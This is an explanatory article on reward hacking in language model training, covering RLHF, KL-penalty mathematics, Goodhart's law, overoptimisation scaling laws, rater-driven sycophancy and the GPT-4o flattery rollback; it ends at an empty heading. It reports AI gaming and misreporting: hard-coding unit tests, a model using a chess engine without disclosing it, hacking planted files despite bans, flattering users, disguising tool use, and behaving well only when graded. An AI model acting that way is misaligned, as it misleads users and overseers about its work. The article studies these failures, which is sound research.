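# Reward hacking and hidden incentives in language model training

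## Rewards, proxies and what counts as reward hacking

Reward hacking is behaviour that earns a machine-learning system a high score in a way its developers did not intend. The standard example comes from *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (Clark and Amodei, OpenAI, 2016), which describes a program that learned by trial and error to play CoastRunners, a boat-racing game. Most people would say the point of the game is to finish the race, but the program learned from the game's score, which rewards hitting targets along the route. It found a lagoon where three targets kept reappearing and circled there, hitting them repeatedly, while its boat caught fire and crashed into others. On average it scored 20 per cent higher than human players.

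In a sense the program was right to go round in circles, because that scored higher than racing. As DeepMind (2020) later pointed out, the points for targets had changed which strategy was best. Developers now train language models on scores too. These are harder to inspect than a points counter, so it helps to know where in training developers use them.

### Where the score comes from

During pretraining, developers train a neural network on a very large amount of text, adjusting its parameters so that it assigns more probability to the word fragment that comes next. The resulting language model can continue almost any document, but continuing a document is different from helping the person who typed a question. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) tried to close that gap for OpenAI's GPT-3 in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, and developers still use recognisable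 versions of their training steps.

OpenAI began with supervised finetuning, in which about 40 contractors wrote good answers to sample requests and the model was trained to imitate those answers. This works only as far as people can write ideal answers. Judging answers is also faster than writing them, so the contractors ranked between four and nine of the model's answers to the same request. Ouyang and colleagues split these rankings, known as preference data, into pairs with one answer preferred to the other. They used the pairs to train a reward model, a second neural network that takes in a request and an answer and outputs a single number.

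The usual link between the pairs and the number is the Bradley–Terry model, which *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) describes as simple and widely used. Write $r(x, y)$ for the score of answer $y$ to request $x$. The probability that a person prefers answer $y_w$ to answer $y_l$ is then

$$P(y_w \succ y_l \mid x) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r(x, y_w) - r(x, y_l))}}$$

If the two scores are equal, the probability is 50 per cent. A lead of one point raises it to about 73 per cent, and a lead of two points to about 88. Training adjusts the reward model's parameters until the formula gives high probability to the choices the contractors made. The formula uses only the difference between scores, so the zero point is arbitrary. Ouyang and colleagues set it by shifting the scores so that the contractors' demonstrations averaged zero.

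So the number estimates which answer a contractor would pick. Truth and usefulness affect it only to the extent that they influenced the contractors' choices, and anything else that influenced those choices affects it too. Two contractors agreed with each other about 73 per cent of the time.

The last step is reinforcement learning, which trains the model without example answers. The model being trained is called the policy, a distribution over possible answers. The policy writes an answer or, in longer tasks, carries out a sequence of actions. Each attempt is called a rollout. A grader scores the rollout, and the training algorithm adjusts the policy's parameters to make high-scoring rollouts more likely. Ouyang and colleagues used the reward model as their grader. They also deducted a penalty when the policy drifted far from the supervised model, to guard against optimising an imperfect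 score too hard.

A grader can be an ordinary program instead of a neural network. For many tasks, the right method is hard to demonstrate but the answer is easy to check, as *What Broke & Why* (2026) explains. A program can compare a mathematical answer with the known result, or check code with unit tests, which run the code on chosen inputs and compare the outputs with the expected ones. A reward computed this way is called a verifiable reward, and it requires no human judgement or reward model. But Wang, Tian and colleagues note in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) that a grader which checks only the final answer cannot distinguish a sound derivation from a guess with invented reasoning attached.

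Developers now chain these methods together. *Rufus-Air* (Chang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes an Amazon recipe with eight stages: supervised finetuning on about nine million examples, six stages of reinforcement learning on reasoning, coding, instruction following and tool use, and a final stage of reinforcement learning on a preference reward. The preference reward comes last because it is the easiest to game, and putting it last shortens the time the policy spends optimising against it. People who run this kind of training therefore already plan around reward hacking, even when they cannot predict what form it will take.

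### Proxy and objective

Each of these scores is a proxy reward, meaning a score that training uses in place of the intended objective. The intended objective is what the developers want the model to do, and nobody ever writes it down in full. Misspecification is any difference between the two. Wang and colleagues use a narrower definition, under which a proxy is misspecified only if it ranks some answers differently from the true objective, so a proxy that doubled every true score would not be misspecified.

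A flaw in a reward may have no effect if the policy never finds it. It matters once it affects training pressure, which is how strongly training pushes a behaviour to become more or less frequent. A hidden incentive is a tendency of the training process to favour some behaviour that nobody specified or noticed. The behaviour may be trivial. *Confusion around the term reward hacking*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, gives the hypothetical example of a reward model that favours the word "genuinely" more than anyone intended. It may also be something developers would very much want to know about, such as telling users what they want to hear.

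Reward hacking is behaviour that earns a high proxy reward in a way the developers did not intend. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Gaming* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) gives a formal definition. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) separates cases where the reward is wrong from cases where the reward is reasonable but the environment has a flaw, such as a bug that lets the program skip the challenge. Developers fix the first kind by rewriting the reward and the second by fixing the bug. *AI Finds A Way* calls the boundary "necessarily fuzzy", however, because the reward and environment together make up the task.

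### Right reward, wrong lesson

A model can also learn the wrong goal from a correct reward. Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization*, describe an agent that had to visit coloured spheres in a particular order. During training, an expert bot always visited them in the right order, and the agent learned to follow it. When the researchers replaced the expert with a bot that used a wrong order, the agent followed that bot too, avoiding obstacles competently while collecting negative reward. The reward had no flaw to exploit, because the agent had only ever received it for the right order. The agent learned the wrong goal because following the bot during training also meant visiting the spheres in the right order.

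Wang and colleagues list goal misgeneralisation among the terms that are synonymous with reward hacking or closely related to it. This grouping is too loose, because the two problems need different fixes. In another experiment by Shah and colleagues, an agent in a grid world collected apples for reward and could pick up shields against monsters. They trained it on episodes of 25 steps, in which monsters were almost always present, and then ran it for 200 steps. It kept collecting shields at the expense of apples after the monsters were gone. The reward needed no correction, and training on episodes of 100 steps solved the problem because the agent then experienced stretches without monsters.

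The line between misspecification and goal misgeneralisation is harder to draw for language models. Shah and colleagues count InstructGPT, the model OpenAI made from GPT-3, as a case of goal misgeneralisation because it gives informative answers even when they are harmful. But Ouyang and colleagues report that they put helpfulness to the user first during training, and asked contractors to put truthfulness and harmlessness first only in the final evaluations, "since this is what we really care about". On that account, the training data already departed from the intended objective, so the case looks at least partly like misspecification. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) notes that the two can occur together, when developers specify a goal imperfectly and the system also generalises it badly.

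### Hacking and seeking

Reward-seeking means choosing actions because of a belief about what the grader rewards. People often confuse it with reward hacking, and Meinke (2026), in *Alex Meinke's Shortform*, distinguished the two with four cases. The boat hacked its reward without seeking it, since it had no concept of reward. The other cases concern a language model with a coding task. The model might see that it could hard-code the unit tests, which means writing the expected outputs into the program instead of computing them. If it does this because it concludes that it would score well, it is both seeking reward and hacking. If it writes proper code because it thinks a grader would probably catch the trick, it is seeking reward but not hacking. A model that solves the problem with no thought of a score does neither.

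Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, likewise hold that reward hacking and reward-seeking do not imply each other. Their example of hacking without reward-seeking is a model that habitually marks difficult tests to be skipped, without any reasoning about the reward. This example is closer to present-day systems than the boat.

A search for hacks would find nothing wrong with a model that writes proper code because it expects a grader, yet the model's good conduct depends on that expectation. Meinke argues that such a model would misbehave as soon as it predicted that graders were absent or easy to fool, and that current models are by now generally reward-seeking. *Models may behave differently in graded episodes*, by contrast, classes many familiar faults of current models as "reward-instilled reflexes" rather than "flexible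 reward-pursuit", because the surface behaviour persists without adapting to serve any further goal. Alex Turner adds that even written reasoning that mentions reward is ambiguous, since different motives can produce the same words and the same action. Settling whether current models seek reward requires experiments that change what a model believes about its grader, which Højmark and colleagues have begun to run.

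### The soft edge of the definition

Much of what people call reward hacking happens where there is no training reward. *Confusion around the term reward hacking* splits the term in two. In "misspecified-reward exploitation", training reinforces an unwanted behaviour because it scores well. In "task gaming", a model cheats on a task set in its prompt. A model that rewrites the tests during an evaluation is gaming the task, but its score isn't used for training. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, concedes this in a footnote quoted in a comment on the essay, but still takes cheating on its evaluations as evidence that the models learned to cheat in training. The essay argues that this inference is too quick, because training with a good reward may have made the models persistent, and that persistence may have led them to cheat. If so, fixing the rewards would not remove the cheating.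 The essay recommends using "reward hacking" only for misspecified-reward exploitation.

The other weakness is the word "intended". In November 2026, Hoang repeated an earlier chess experiment on Astra, an OpenAI model (*Reward-Hacking is potentially ill-defined*). The prompt told the model that it was "being evaluated on your ability to play chess", that the aim was to measure its ability to beat the best chess algorithms, and that only a win would score. Astra ran the chess engine Stockfish in all 20 games, won 19 and drew one, and never disclosed the engine in its final output.

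Hoang then asked whether "your ability" excludes tools for a model trained to use them. A new prompt used the phrase "your own ability" and linked to a short definition: the capacity to do a task through one's own knowledge, understanding and reasoning. The definition did not mention engines. Astra read it, did not use the engine in any of the 5 games, and lost them all. Hoang then tried 41 variants of the prompt and found that replacing "your ability" with "your own reasoning" was nearly enough by itself to prevent engine use, which occurred in 1 of 10 games.

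The samples are small, but a drop from 20 of 20 to 0 of 5 is too large to be luck. Hoang concludes that the original result is weaker evidence of a model knowingly breaking a rule, because failing to infer an unstated rule differs from breaking a stated one. That seems right, but besides clearing up an ambiguity, the definition said that the decisions "must originate from your own thinking", which comes close to ruling out an engine. A model that had understood the first prompt, and used the engine because nothing forbade it, might also have stopped once it was given this definition. The results therefore can't distinguish a model that misunderstood the prompt from one that looked for a loophole.

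Results from other games suggest that ambiguous instructions explain only some of the hacking. In *Hack-Verifiable Environments*, Roth, Samanta and colleagues (2026) planted solution files and buggy source code alongside Wordle and two other puzzles, then counted how often five models exploited them. The instructions ranged from the rules alone, to an order to follow them, to an explicit ban on hacking. Every model hacked less as the instructions became stricter, as Hoang's result would suggest, but some hacking continued under the explicit ban, which is hard to explain by unclear rules. Some of this remaining hacking may not be cheating, since Roth and colleagues acknowledge that a model might open a planted file out of curiosity.

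Brendan Long, replying to Hoang, made a more practical objection. An experimenter can try different phrasings of a request to see which one works, but someone who relies on a model for real work has to know beforehand that it will do what they intend. On this view, a hack caused by a misread instruction is still a failure, and a clearer prompt fixes it only for people who already know what was unclear.

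What the model understood matters even less in training. Reward hacking is defined by what the developers intended, so a system can do it without understanding anything, as the boat did. If Astra's games had been training rollouts, each win with the engine would have scored 1, and the algorithm would have made engine use more likely, whether it began as a misreading of the instruction or a deliberate evasion of it. An ambiguous instruction combined with a score based only on the result is itself a misspecified reward.

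## How a small error in the reward becomes a habit of the model

For an idealised version of the usual training objective, we can calculate how much more likely a rewarded behaviour becomes. The increase is often far larger than the size of the reward would suggest.

### Tilting the starting model

Ouyang and colleagues deducted a penalty when the policy drifted from the model it started as. The standard measure of this drift is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL divergence. Fix a request, and write $\pi_0(y)$ for the probability that the starting model gives answer $y$ and $\pi(y)$ for the probability that the trained policy gives it. Then

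$$D_{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_0) = \sum_y \pi(y) \log \frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_0(y)}$$

The divergence is zero when the two models agree, and it grows as the policy concentrates on answers that the starting model rarely gave. With natural logarithms its unit is the nat. Training looks for the policy that maximises

$$\sum_y \pi(y)\, r(y) - \beta\, D_{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_0)$$

where $r(y)$ is the reward and $\beta$ sets the price of drifting.

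To find the maximum, imagine moving a sliver of probability from one answer to another. At the best policy no such move helps, so an extra sliver must be worth the same on every answer. Differentiating the objective with respect to $\pi(y)$ gives that worth as $r(y) - \beta \log(\pi(y)/\pi_0(y)) - \beta$. Setting it equal to a constant and rearranging gives

$$\pi^*(y) = \frac{1}{Z}\, \pi_0(y)\, e^{r(y)/\beta}, \qquad Z = \sum_y \pi_0(y)\, e^{r(y)/\beta}$$

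Training therefore multiplies each answer's probability by $e^{r(y)/\beta}$, and dividing by $Z$ makes the probabilities add up to one. *EXACT* (2026), a paper on personalising language models, gives the full derivation and notes that the objective is strictly concave, so it has only one maximum. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, interpret the result as a Bayesian update in which the starting model is the prior belief and the exponentiated reward is the evidence.

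Suppose a certain word appears in 1 per cent of the starting model's answers, and the reward model adds 0.2 to the score of any answer containing it, whatever else the answer contains. Let $\beta$ be 0.05. The odds of an answer containing the word are then multiplied by $e^{0.2/0.05} = e^4$, or about 55. They rise from 1:99 to about 55:99, so the word ends up in about 36 per cent of answers.

Under the Bradley–Terry formula, a bonus of 0.2 means that people choose the answer with the word 55 times out of 100 when two answers are otherwise equal. The contractors who ranked answers for Ouyang and colleagues often disagreed with each other, so such a slight preference would be hard to spot in their choices. But the tilt raises these odds, 1.22 to 1, to the power $1/\beta$, which is 20 here. This has the same effect on the policy as combining the judgments of 20 independent judges who all lean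 slightly toward the word.

The average score would not give the habit away either. It rises by less than 0.07, of which the penalty for drifting takes back about 0.05. Small changes in the bonus, on the other hand, make a large difference to the outcome:

| Bonus for the word | Odds multiplied by | Share of answers with the word |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1% |
| 0.1 | 7 | 7% |
| 0.2 | 55 | 36% |
| 0.3 | 403 | 80% |
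| 0.4 | 2,981 | 97% |

### Which behaviours grow

Few traits add a fixed amount to every answer. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, derive the general rule while studying why models agree with users' false beliefs. If a fraction $p$ of the starting model's answers have some trait, training changes that fraction by

$$\frac{p(1-p)\,(m_1 - m_0)}{Z}$$

where $m_1$ is the average of $e^{r/\beta}$ over answers with the trait and $m_0$ is the average over answers without it. The trait spreads exactly when $m_1$ is larger. If the starting model never shows the trait, $p$ is zero and no reward can make it appear.

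When $\beta$ is large, training changes the model only slightly, and a trait spreads if answers that have it score higher on average. When $\beta$ is small, comparing averages fails because the exponential gives most of the weight to the best-scoring answers. Suppose that, among answers with a trait, nine in ten score 0.1 below answers without it, and one in ten scores 0.4 above them. The trait lowers the average reward, and with $\beta = 1$ training makes it slightly rarer. With $\beta = 0.05$, the odds of the trait grow about 300-fold, so a trait that began in 1 per cent of answers ends up in 75 per cent. A developer who compared only average rewards would have expected the trait to become rarer.

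With pass-or-fail rewards, such as unit tests, by contrast, every passing answer gets the same factor, so the formula drives out failures but keeps passing answers in their original proportions. Suppose that on a hard problem the starting model writes a real solution once in 1,000 attempts and a hard-coded one that passes the tests once in 100. After training, nearly every answer passes, but ten out of eleven passing answers are hard-coded. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) predicts that real training with a small $\beta$ will favor ever fewer of the passing answers, because a network can easily learn to repeat one of them but may be unable to represent the ideal mixture.

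*Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues, 2026) reports that some recent training recipes drop the penalty for rule-based rewards, since it slows training and may not improve results. This amounts to letting $\beta$ shrink to zero in the formula. As Korbak and colleagues point out, the optimal policy then gives only the top-scoring answer, which would be undesirable even if the reward were perfect.

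Other developers keep the penalty but periodically reset the starting model to the current policy. The factors from each round then multiply. In the example above, a second full round of training would raise the total factor to $e^8$, and the word would appear in 97 per cent of answers. Resets need not do harm overall. Ackermann and colleagues found that they led the policy to regions where the reward model was more accurate, and improved its results on a summarisation task.

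All these figures describe perfect optimisation of an unrestricted policy. Shapira and colleagues note that practical algorithms approximate this result only near convergence and with a flexible enough network. A run that stops early will fall short of it, and a behaviour too rare to appear in any rollout receives no reward. A real run may therefore reach the 36 per cent slowly or not at all.

### Can a proxy be safe to optimise?

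An obvious response is to look for a proxy whose errors do not matter. Skalse and colleagues asked when such a proxy exists. Let $J_1(\pi)$ and $J_2(\pi)$ be the average total reward that policy $\pi$ earns under two reward functions, one of them the proxy and the other the true reward. The pair is hackable, relative to a given set of policies, if the set contains two policies $\pi$ and $\pi'$ with

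$$J_1(\pi) < J_1(\pi') \quad \text{and} \quad J_2(\pi) > J_2(\pi')$$

In other words, some change of policy raises one reward and lowers the other. If there is no such change, the pair is unhackable.

This standard is demanding because a proxy can rank every answer correctly and still rank policies wrongly. Suppose a request has three possible answers, worth 10, 8 and 0 to the developers, and the proxy scores them 10, 4 and 0. The proxy puts the answers in the right order, so it is not misspecified under the narrower definition that Wang and colleagues use. A policy that always gives the second answer earns a true reward of 8 and a proxy reward of 4. A policy that chooses between the first and third answers by coin toss averages 5 on both, so it scores higher on the proxy even though its true reward is lower.

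Skalse and colleagues proved that this problem is almost universal. Their theorem covers any set of policies that contains an open set, meaning that it includes some policy along with every sufficiently small adjustment of its probabilities. On such a set, two rewards are unhackable only if they rank all the policies identically or if one of them gives every policy the same value.

The proof is easiest to see with a single request. A policy is then a list of probabilities, and its average reward is a weighted sum of them. Policies with equal average reward therefore lie on a flat sheet, the sheets for different averages are parallel, and the reward increases fastest at right angles to them. If two rewards increase fastest in different directions, any open set of policies contains a small step that raises one reward and lowers the other. For tasks with many actions, Skalse and colleagues replace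 the probabilities with visit counts, which are the expected number of times a policy takes each action in each situation, with later visits counting for less. Total reward is a weighted sum of these counts, and an open set of policies corresponds to an open set of visit counts, so the same argument applies.

The theorem still holds if the set contains only near-optimal policies or only nearly deterministic ones. The same reasoning applies to the set of all policies within a fixed divergence of the starting model, since that set also includes every small adjustment of the starting model's probabilities.

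On a finite set of policies, by contrast, every reward has an unhackable partner that is neither trivial nor equivalent to it, as long as at least two of the policies have different visit counts. Skalse and colleagues give the example of a robot that either cleans or skips each of three rooms, whose owner values all three equally. A proxy that rewards only the attic and the bedroom is unhackable, because it never gives a higher score to a plan that the owner values less. If the proxy rewards only the attic, it becomes hackable, because it scores cleaning the attic alone above cleaning the other two rooms.

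Language models fall somewhere in between. A network has far fewer parameters than there are possible texts, so the policies it can represent need not contain an open set, and the theorem may not strictly apply. But there is no reason to expect the policies it cannot represent to be exactly the harmful ones, and Skalse and colleagues conclude that learned rewards are "almost certainly hackable".

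The theorem also does not cover how much damage a hack does or whether training will find it. In the example with three answers, training that ran to the end would settle on the first answer, which is the best under both rewards. Skalse and colleagues concede that their definition is arguably too strict. It counts a pair of rewards as hackable even if they disagree only about a policy with a very high true reward and a low proxy reward, and training may be unlikely to reach such a policy. Their example is that an agent learning to wash dishes is unlikely to solve climate change. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) offers a definition closer to practice, in which the proxy tracks the true reward under the starting policy, but optimising the proxy breaks the correlation and leaves the true reward lower than at the start.

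### Four ways for a measure to fail

Economists noticed this problem first. In 1975 Charles Goodhart remarked, about monetary policy, that a reliable pattern in the data tends to break down once someone tries to use it for control. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) traces the later wording, "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure," to Keith Hoskin and credits Marilyn Strathern with popularising it. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) sorts the mechanisms covered by the saying into four types.

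The mildest form of Goodhart's law is regressional. If a proxy equals the goal plus random noise, choosing the highest proxy scores also selects for noise that happened to raise them, so the winners are worse than their scores suggest. *Embedded Agency* (2019) gives the example of picking basketball players by height alone. Tall players are better on average, but the tallest is probably not the best. This effect occurs with every imperfect measure, though with well-behaved noise, selecting harder still improves results on the goal.

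In the extremal variant, selection leads to cases where the old relationship no longer holds. Manheim and Garrabrant describe a wind gauge that reads too low above its design range, so a relationship between readings and damage learned in ordinary weather fails in a storm.

Causal failures come from acting on a correlation as if it were a cause. Test scores correlate with learning, but a teacher who alters the scores teaches nobody anything. The word in the example could work the same way. If people liked it only because thoughtful answers happened to contain it, inserting it would raise an answer's score without making the answer more thoughtful.

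The adversarial variant involves a second party with goals of its own. Manheim and Garrabrant retell the possibly legendary story of a bounty on dead cobras in colonial India that led people to breed cobras. They reserve the name "cobra effect" for cases where a regulator creates the other party's motive by rewarding the metric. Reinforcement learning can fit this description closely, because the developers' reward may create the policy's incentive to exploit the measure.

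### The overoptimisation curves

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured how far developers can optimise against a measure before it fails, which the four mechanisms do not show. They used models of the GPT-3 generation. Human judgements were too expensive for the number of measurements they needed, so they replaced people with a "gold" reward model of 6 billion parameters. The gold model labelled pairs of answers, and they trained smaller proxy models on 90,000 of these comparisons. They then optimised against a proxy and tracked the gold score.

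They did this in two ways. In best-of-$n$ sampling, the policy writes $n$ answers and the proxy picks one, which involves no further training of the policy. The other way was reinforcement learning. With $d = \sqrt{D_{KL}}$, and with $a$ and $b$ as constants fitted separately for each method, the gain in gold score followed

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d\,(a - b\,d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(a - b \log d)$$

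Both curves rise, peak and fall. The first formula peaks at $d = a/2b$, and the gain falls to zero when $d$ is twice that, at four times the divergence. The second peaks at $d = e^{a/b - 1}$, and the gain falls to zero at about 7.4 times the peak's divergence. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-$n$ formula from data up to $n = 1{,}000$, and it then predicted the results up to $n = 60{,}000$.

Larger proxies had a smaller $b$, so optimisation could go further before the gold score fell. Proxies of every size were barely better than chance when trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons. A larger policy gained less from optimisation, but its gold score peaked at almost the same divergence. Surprisingly, the KL penalty did not improve the gold score at any given divergence. It worked like stopping training early, though Gao and colleagues warn that this could depend on their settings.

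They attribute the fall mainly to extremal failure. For example, a reward model trained on answers of ordinary length, where longer ones won, may go on rewarding length far outside that range. If the only error were normally distributed noise, independent of quality, the gold score would rise by a fixed fraction of every rise in the proxy score and would never fall. The experiment also left out the gap between what real people choose and what they want, because the gold model was correct by definition.

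Direct alignment algorithms show similar curves, even though they adjust the policy directly from preference pairs and train no separate reward model to overoptimise. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the formula for reinforcement learning also fits these algorithms when GPT-4's judgements replace the gold score. Correcting for answer length did not prevent the decline in judged quality and may have made it worse.

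Gao and colleagues had found no clean rule for the amount of preference data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, supply one. With $M$ comparisons and a divergence budget of $K$ nats, they prove in a simplified model that the achievable gain grows roughly as

$$\sqrt{\min(\log M,\, K)}$$

Divergence beyond about $\log M$ therefore brings no gain and risks overoptimisation. More data helps only slowly, because squaring the number of comparisons, say from 600 to 360,000, raises the ceiling by only about 41 per cent. The rule closely fitted the peak gold scores in tests with a gold model of 70 billion parameters and proxies of up to 4 billion. For the smallest proxy, $\log M$ fitted about as well as its square root, but the results clearly ruled out growth in proportion to $M$ or $\sqrt{M}$. The tests selected and reweighted sampled answers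 and did not train a policy, so it is still unknown whether the rule holds for full reinforcement learning.

### Rare, enormous errors

Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) show in *Catastrophic Goodhart* that, for one kind of error, no divergence limit, however tight, can serve its purpose of keeping the policy where the reward model is reliable.

A distribution is heavy-tailed if the probability of exceeding $x$ shrinks more slowly than any exponential $e^{-tx}$ with $t > 0$. Extreme values are still rare, but less rare than their size would suggest. Suppose that the proxy reward is heavy-tailed under the starting model, and that a policy behaves exactly like the starting model except that it produces answers scoring above $x$ about $1/x$ of the time. This raises the average reward by about one point, because a reward of $x$ arrives once in $x$ answers. If such answers originally had probability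 $q$, the cost in divergence is about

$$\frac{1}{x} \log \frac{1/x}{q}$$

With a heavy tail, $q = 1/x^3$, the extra point of average reward adds about 0.014 nats of divergence at $x = 1{,}000$ and about 0.00003 at $x = 1{,}000{,}000$. With a light tail, $q = e^{-x}$, it adds about 1 nat at both values. So with heavy tails a policy can raise its average reward by any amount with almost no divergence, by hacking more rarely and more extremely. The tilting formula also fails, because $Z$ is infinite and there is no best policy.

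Such a policy gains nothing in true quality. If quality is light-tailed, a policy that barely diverges from the starting model must have almost the same average quality, so keeping divergence this low prevents improvement as well as harm. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024), an independent analysis, finds a worse result for power-law errors with thicker tails than the goal, where a higher score among the top proxy scores goes with lower true value.

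Kwa and colleagues tested whether two open reward models, with about 1.4 and 7 billion parameters, have heavy-tailed scores. The scores looked roughly normal for the most part. They also searched for token sequences that the larger model would score very highly. Using the best of these in 1 per cent of answers would have required more than 13 nats of KL divergence and raised the average reward by less than 0.03. This is good evidence against the catastrophic case for these models, although no search can cover all possible texts.

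Light-tailed errors are not enough for safety, however. Kwa and colleagues prove that quality keeps rising as the penalty is loosened if quality has no upper limit and the errors are light-tailed and independent of quality. Gao and colleagues nevertheless saw quality fall, most likely, according to Kwa and colleagues, because errors depend on quality. In one of their examples, the reward is right on average at every level of quality, but noisy for middling answers and exact for very good and very bad ones. The highest scores then go to middling answers whose errors happen to raise their scores, and strong selection for reward brings average quality back to where it started.

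Capping the reward removes heavy tails but can introduce a new error. Kwa and colleagues give the example of a trading system whose capped reward ignores the size of very large losses. A cap also does not prevent ordinary hacking. The reward from a unit test is already capped at the value of a pass, and hard-coded solutions still became dominant in the earlier example.

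## Where unintended rewards come from

Training amplifies a reward's tilt towards bad answers but does not create it. Shapira and colleagues trace the tilt to different sources depending on the grader. Unit tests or a proof checker favour bad answers when somebody has specified the check wrongly, whereas a reward model may favour them because it has accurately learned its raters' preferences.

### From raters to reward models

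Sycophancy is the habit of telling users what they want to hear. When a user states a false belief, a rater may prefer an answer that agrees with it over one that corrects it. Shapira and colleagues suggest that the rater may share the mistake, or may find agreement more supportive even when they know the belief is false. They cite earlier evidence that people more often prefer answers that match the user's beliefs, even after accounting for truthfulness and other qualities.

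If shared mistakes matter much, the bias should be worst when the person who wrote the request also rates the answers. Shapira and colleagues only conjecture this, but ChatGPT's thumbs-up button does collect ratings from the users who wrote the requests.

The same raters can reward agreement with a climate sceptic and agreement with a climate activist. A reward model trained on both sets of choices can learn to score agreement highly in general. Balancing the topics in the data does not remove this bias, because the bias is towards whatever view the user holds.

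Only comparisons between an agreeing answer $y_1$ and a correcting answer $y_0$ can teach this. Shapira and colleagues average the log-odds of the raters' choices over such pairs:

$$B(x) = \mathbb{E}\left[\log \frac{P(y_1 \succ y_0 \mid x)}{P(y_0 \succ y_1 \mid x)}\right]$$

If the Bradley–Terry formula fits the raters' choices exactly and there is enough data, the reward model scores agreement higher on average precisely when $B(x)$ is positive. Agreement can win most of the votes and still score lower on average. Suppose 60 per cent of raters prefer agreement to each of nine corrections out of ten, but the tenth correction is so good that only 1 per cent prefer agreement to it. Agreement wins 54 per cent of the votes, yet $B(x)$ is about −0.09, so corrections score slightly higher on average.

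Real reward models fit the raters' choices less well, and can add biases of their own. The data record which answer raters preferred but not why, so if the preferred answers tended to be longer, more confident and more agreeable, the model may reward any of these traits. Shapira and colleagues prove that a bias among raters is guaranteed to carry over to the reward only when it is large compared with the reward model's error on the same pairs, and they construct a case in which it does not. Checking the raters' choices is therefore not enough, and the reward model needs checking too. The public reward models they tested gave agreement a higher average score on roughly 30 to 40 per cent of prompts containing a user's mistake. Picking the highest-scoring of many answers made sycophancy more common on those prompts and less common on the others.

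### GPT-4o's flattery

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT that made the model noticeably more sycophantic. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), a post-mortem published a week later, the model flattered users and also validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions.

OpenAI trains ChatGPT's models on several reward signals at once, each with its own weight. The update combined changes meant to make better use of user feedback, memory and fresher data, and each had looked beneficial on its own. One change added a reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened its main reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check", and that user feedback probably amplified the shift towards sycophancy because it can favour agreeable answers.

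A calculation with invented numbers shows how this could happen without a fault in the main signal. Suppose the main signal takes 0.2 points off a flattering answer and user feedback adds 0.3. If the main signal has 80 per cent of the weight, flattery loses 0.1 points overall. With $\beta = 0.05$, the tilting formula cuts the odds of flattery to about a seventh. If the two signals have equal weight, flattery gains 0.05 points and its odds rise 2.7-fold. Testing each signal separately would not reveal this difference, because the two signals give the same scores in both cases.

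OpenAI had several checks in place before the launch:

- Its offline evaluations, which run the model on prepared sets of prompts, generally looked good. None of those used to approve a launch measured sycophancy.
- In A/B tests, which give the new version to a small number of users and compare results, people seemed to like the model.
- Expert testers spent time talking to it, and some said that its behaviour "felt" slightly off. Sycophancy was not an explicit item in their testing, and some were more concerned about changes in tone and style.

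The A/B tests were a poor check for flattery because their measures included thumbs-up and thumbs-down feedback, the same kind OpenAI had just added to the reward. A model that learned to earn approval by flattering users would do well in the tests for the same reason it did well in training.

OpenAI chose the positive numbers over the testers' impressions and launched the model, a decision it later called "the wrong call". Slashdot's *How OpenAI Reacted When Some ChatGPT Users Lost Touch with Reality*, which summarises a New York Times investigation, describes a firmer warning. It says the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone raised concerns about the model but lost the argument when A/B tests showed that users kept coming back.

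By Sunday 27 April, after two days of monitoring, OpenAI had concluded that the model's behaviour did not meet its expectations. Late that night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that precede every conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version of the model, which took about 24 hours. The post-mortem cites safety concerns including mental health, emotional over-reliance and risky behaviour. In its first statement, which the forum post *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025) quotes, OpenAI said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and had not fully accounted for how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time.

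Restoring the old version brought back more balanced answers, which is good evidence that the update caused the flattery. But the rollback reversed every change at once, so it can't show which part of the update was responsible. OpenAI calls its explanation an early assessment and says it has no evidence that memory broadly increases sycophancy. It published no results from retraining the model without the thumbs-up signal.

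### Tests that reward the wrong work

Automatic checks avoid the rater's taste for agreement but can contain mistakes. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, by Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, describes a behaviour that appeared with GPT-5.1 and that OpenAI calls "calculator hacking". The model used its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had searched for something. According to a passage, apparently from OpenAI, quoted by the forum commenter Jayjader, the cause was a training bug that "inadvertently rewarded superficial web-tool use", and calculator hacking made up most of GPT-5.1's deceptive behaviour after release. Williams and colleagues still measured about 35 cases per 100,000 turns in GPT-5.4.

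A test can also reject correct work. *Simulated Users & Sad AIs*, an essay about why models still hack rewards, cites two audits. The research group Epoch AI found errors in about a third of the official solutions to FrontierMath, a set of hard problems reviewed by expert mathematicians. OpenAI audited part of SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark, and found that 18.8 per cent of the audited tasks had tests for functions that the task description did not specify.

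Developers built both sets for evaluation, but similar errors in a training set could reinforce unintended behavior. If the answer key is wrong, correct reasoning never earns the reward. A rollout earns it only by guessing the key's wrong answer, finding the key or interfering with the grader, and training makes that behavior more likely. A policy that does none of these learns nothing from the problem, so such errors are most dangerous when the model is capable and the grader is poorly protected.

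### What training leaves out

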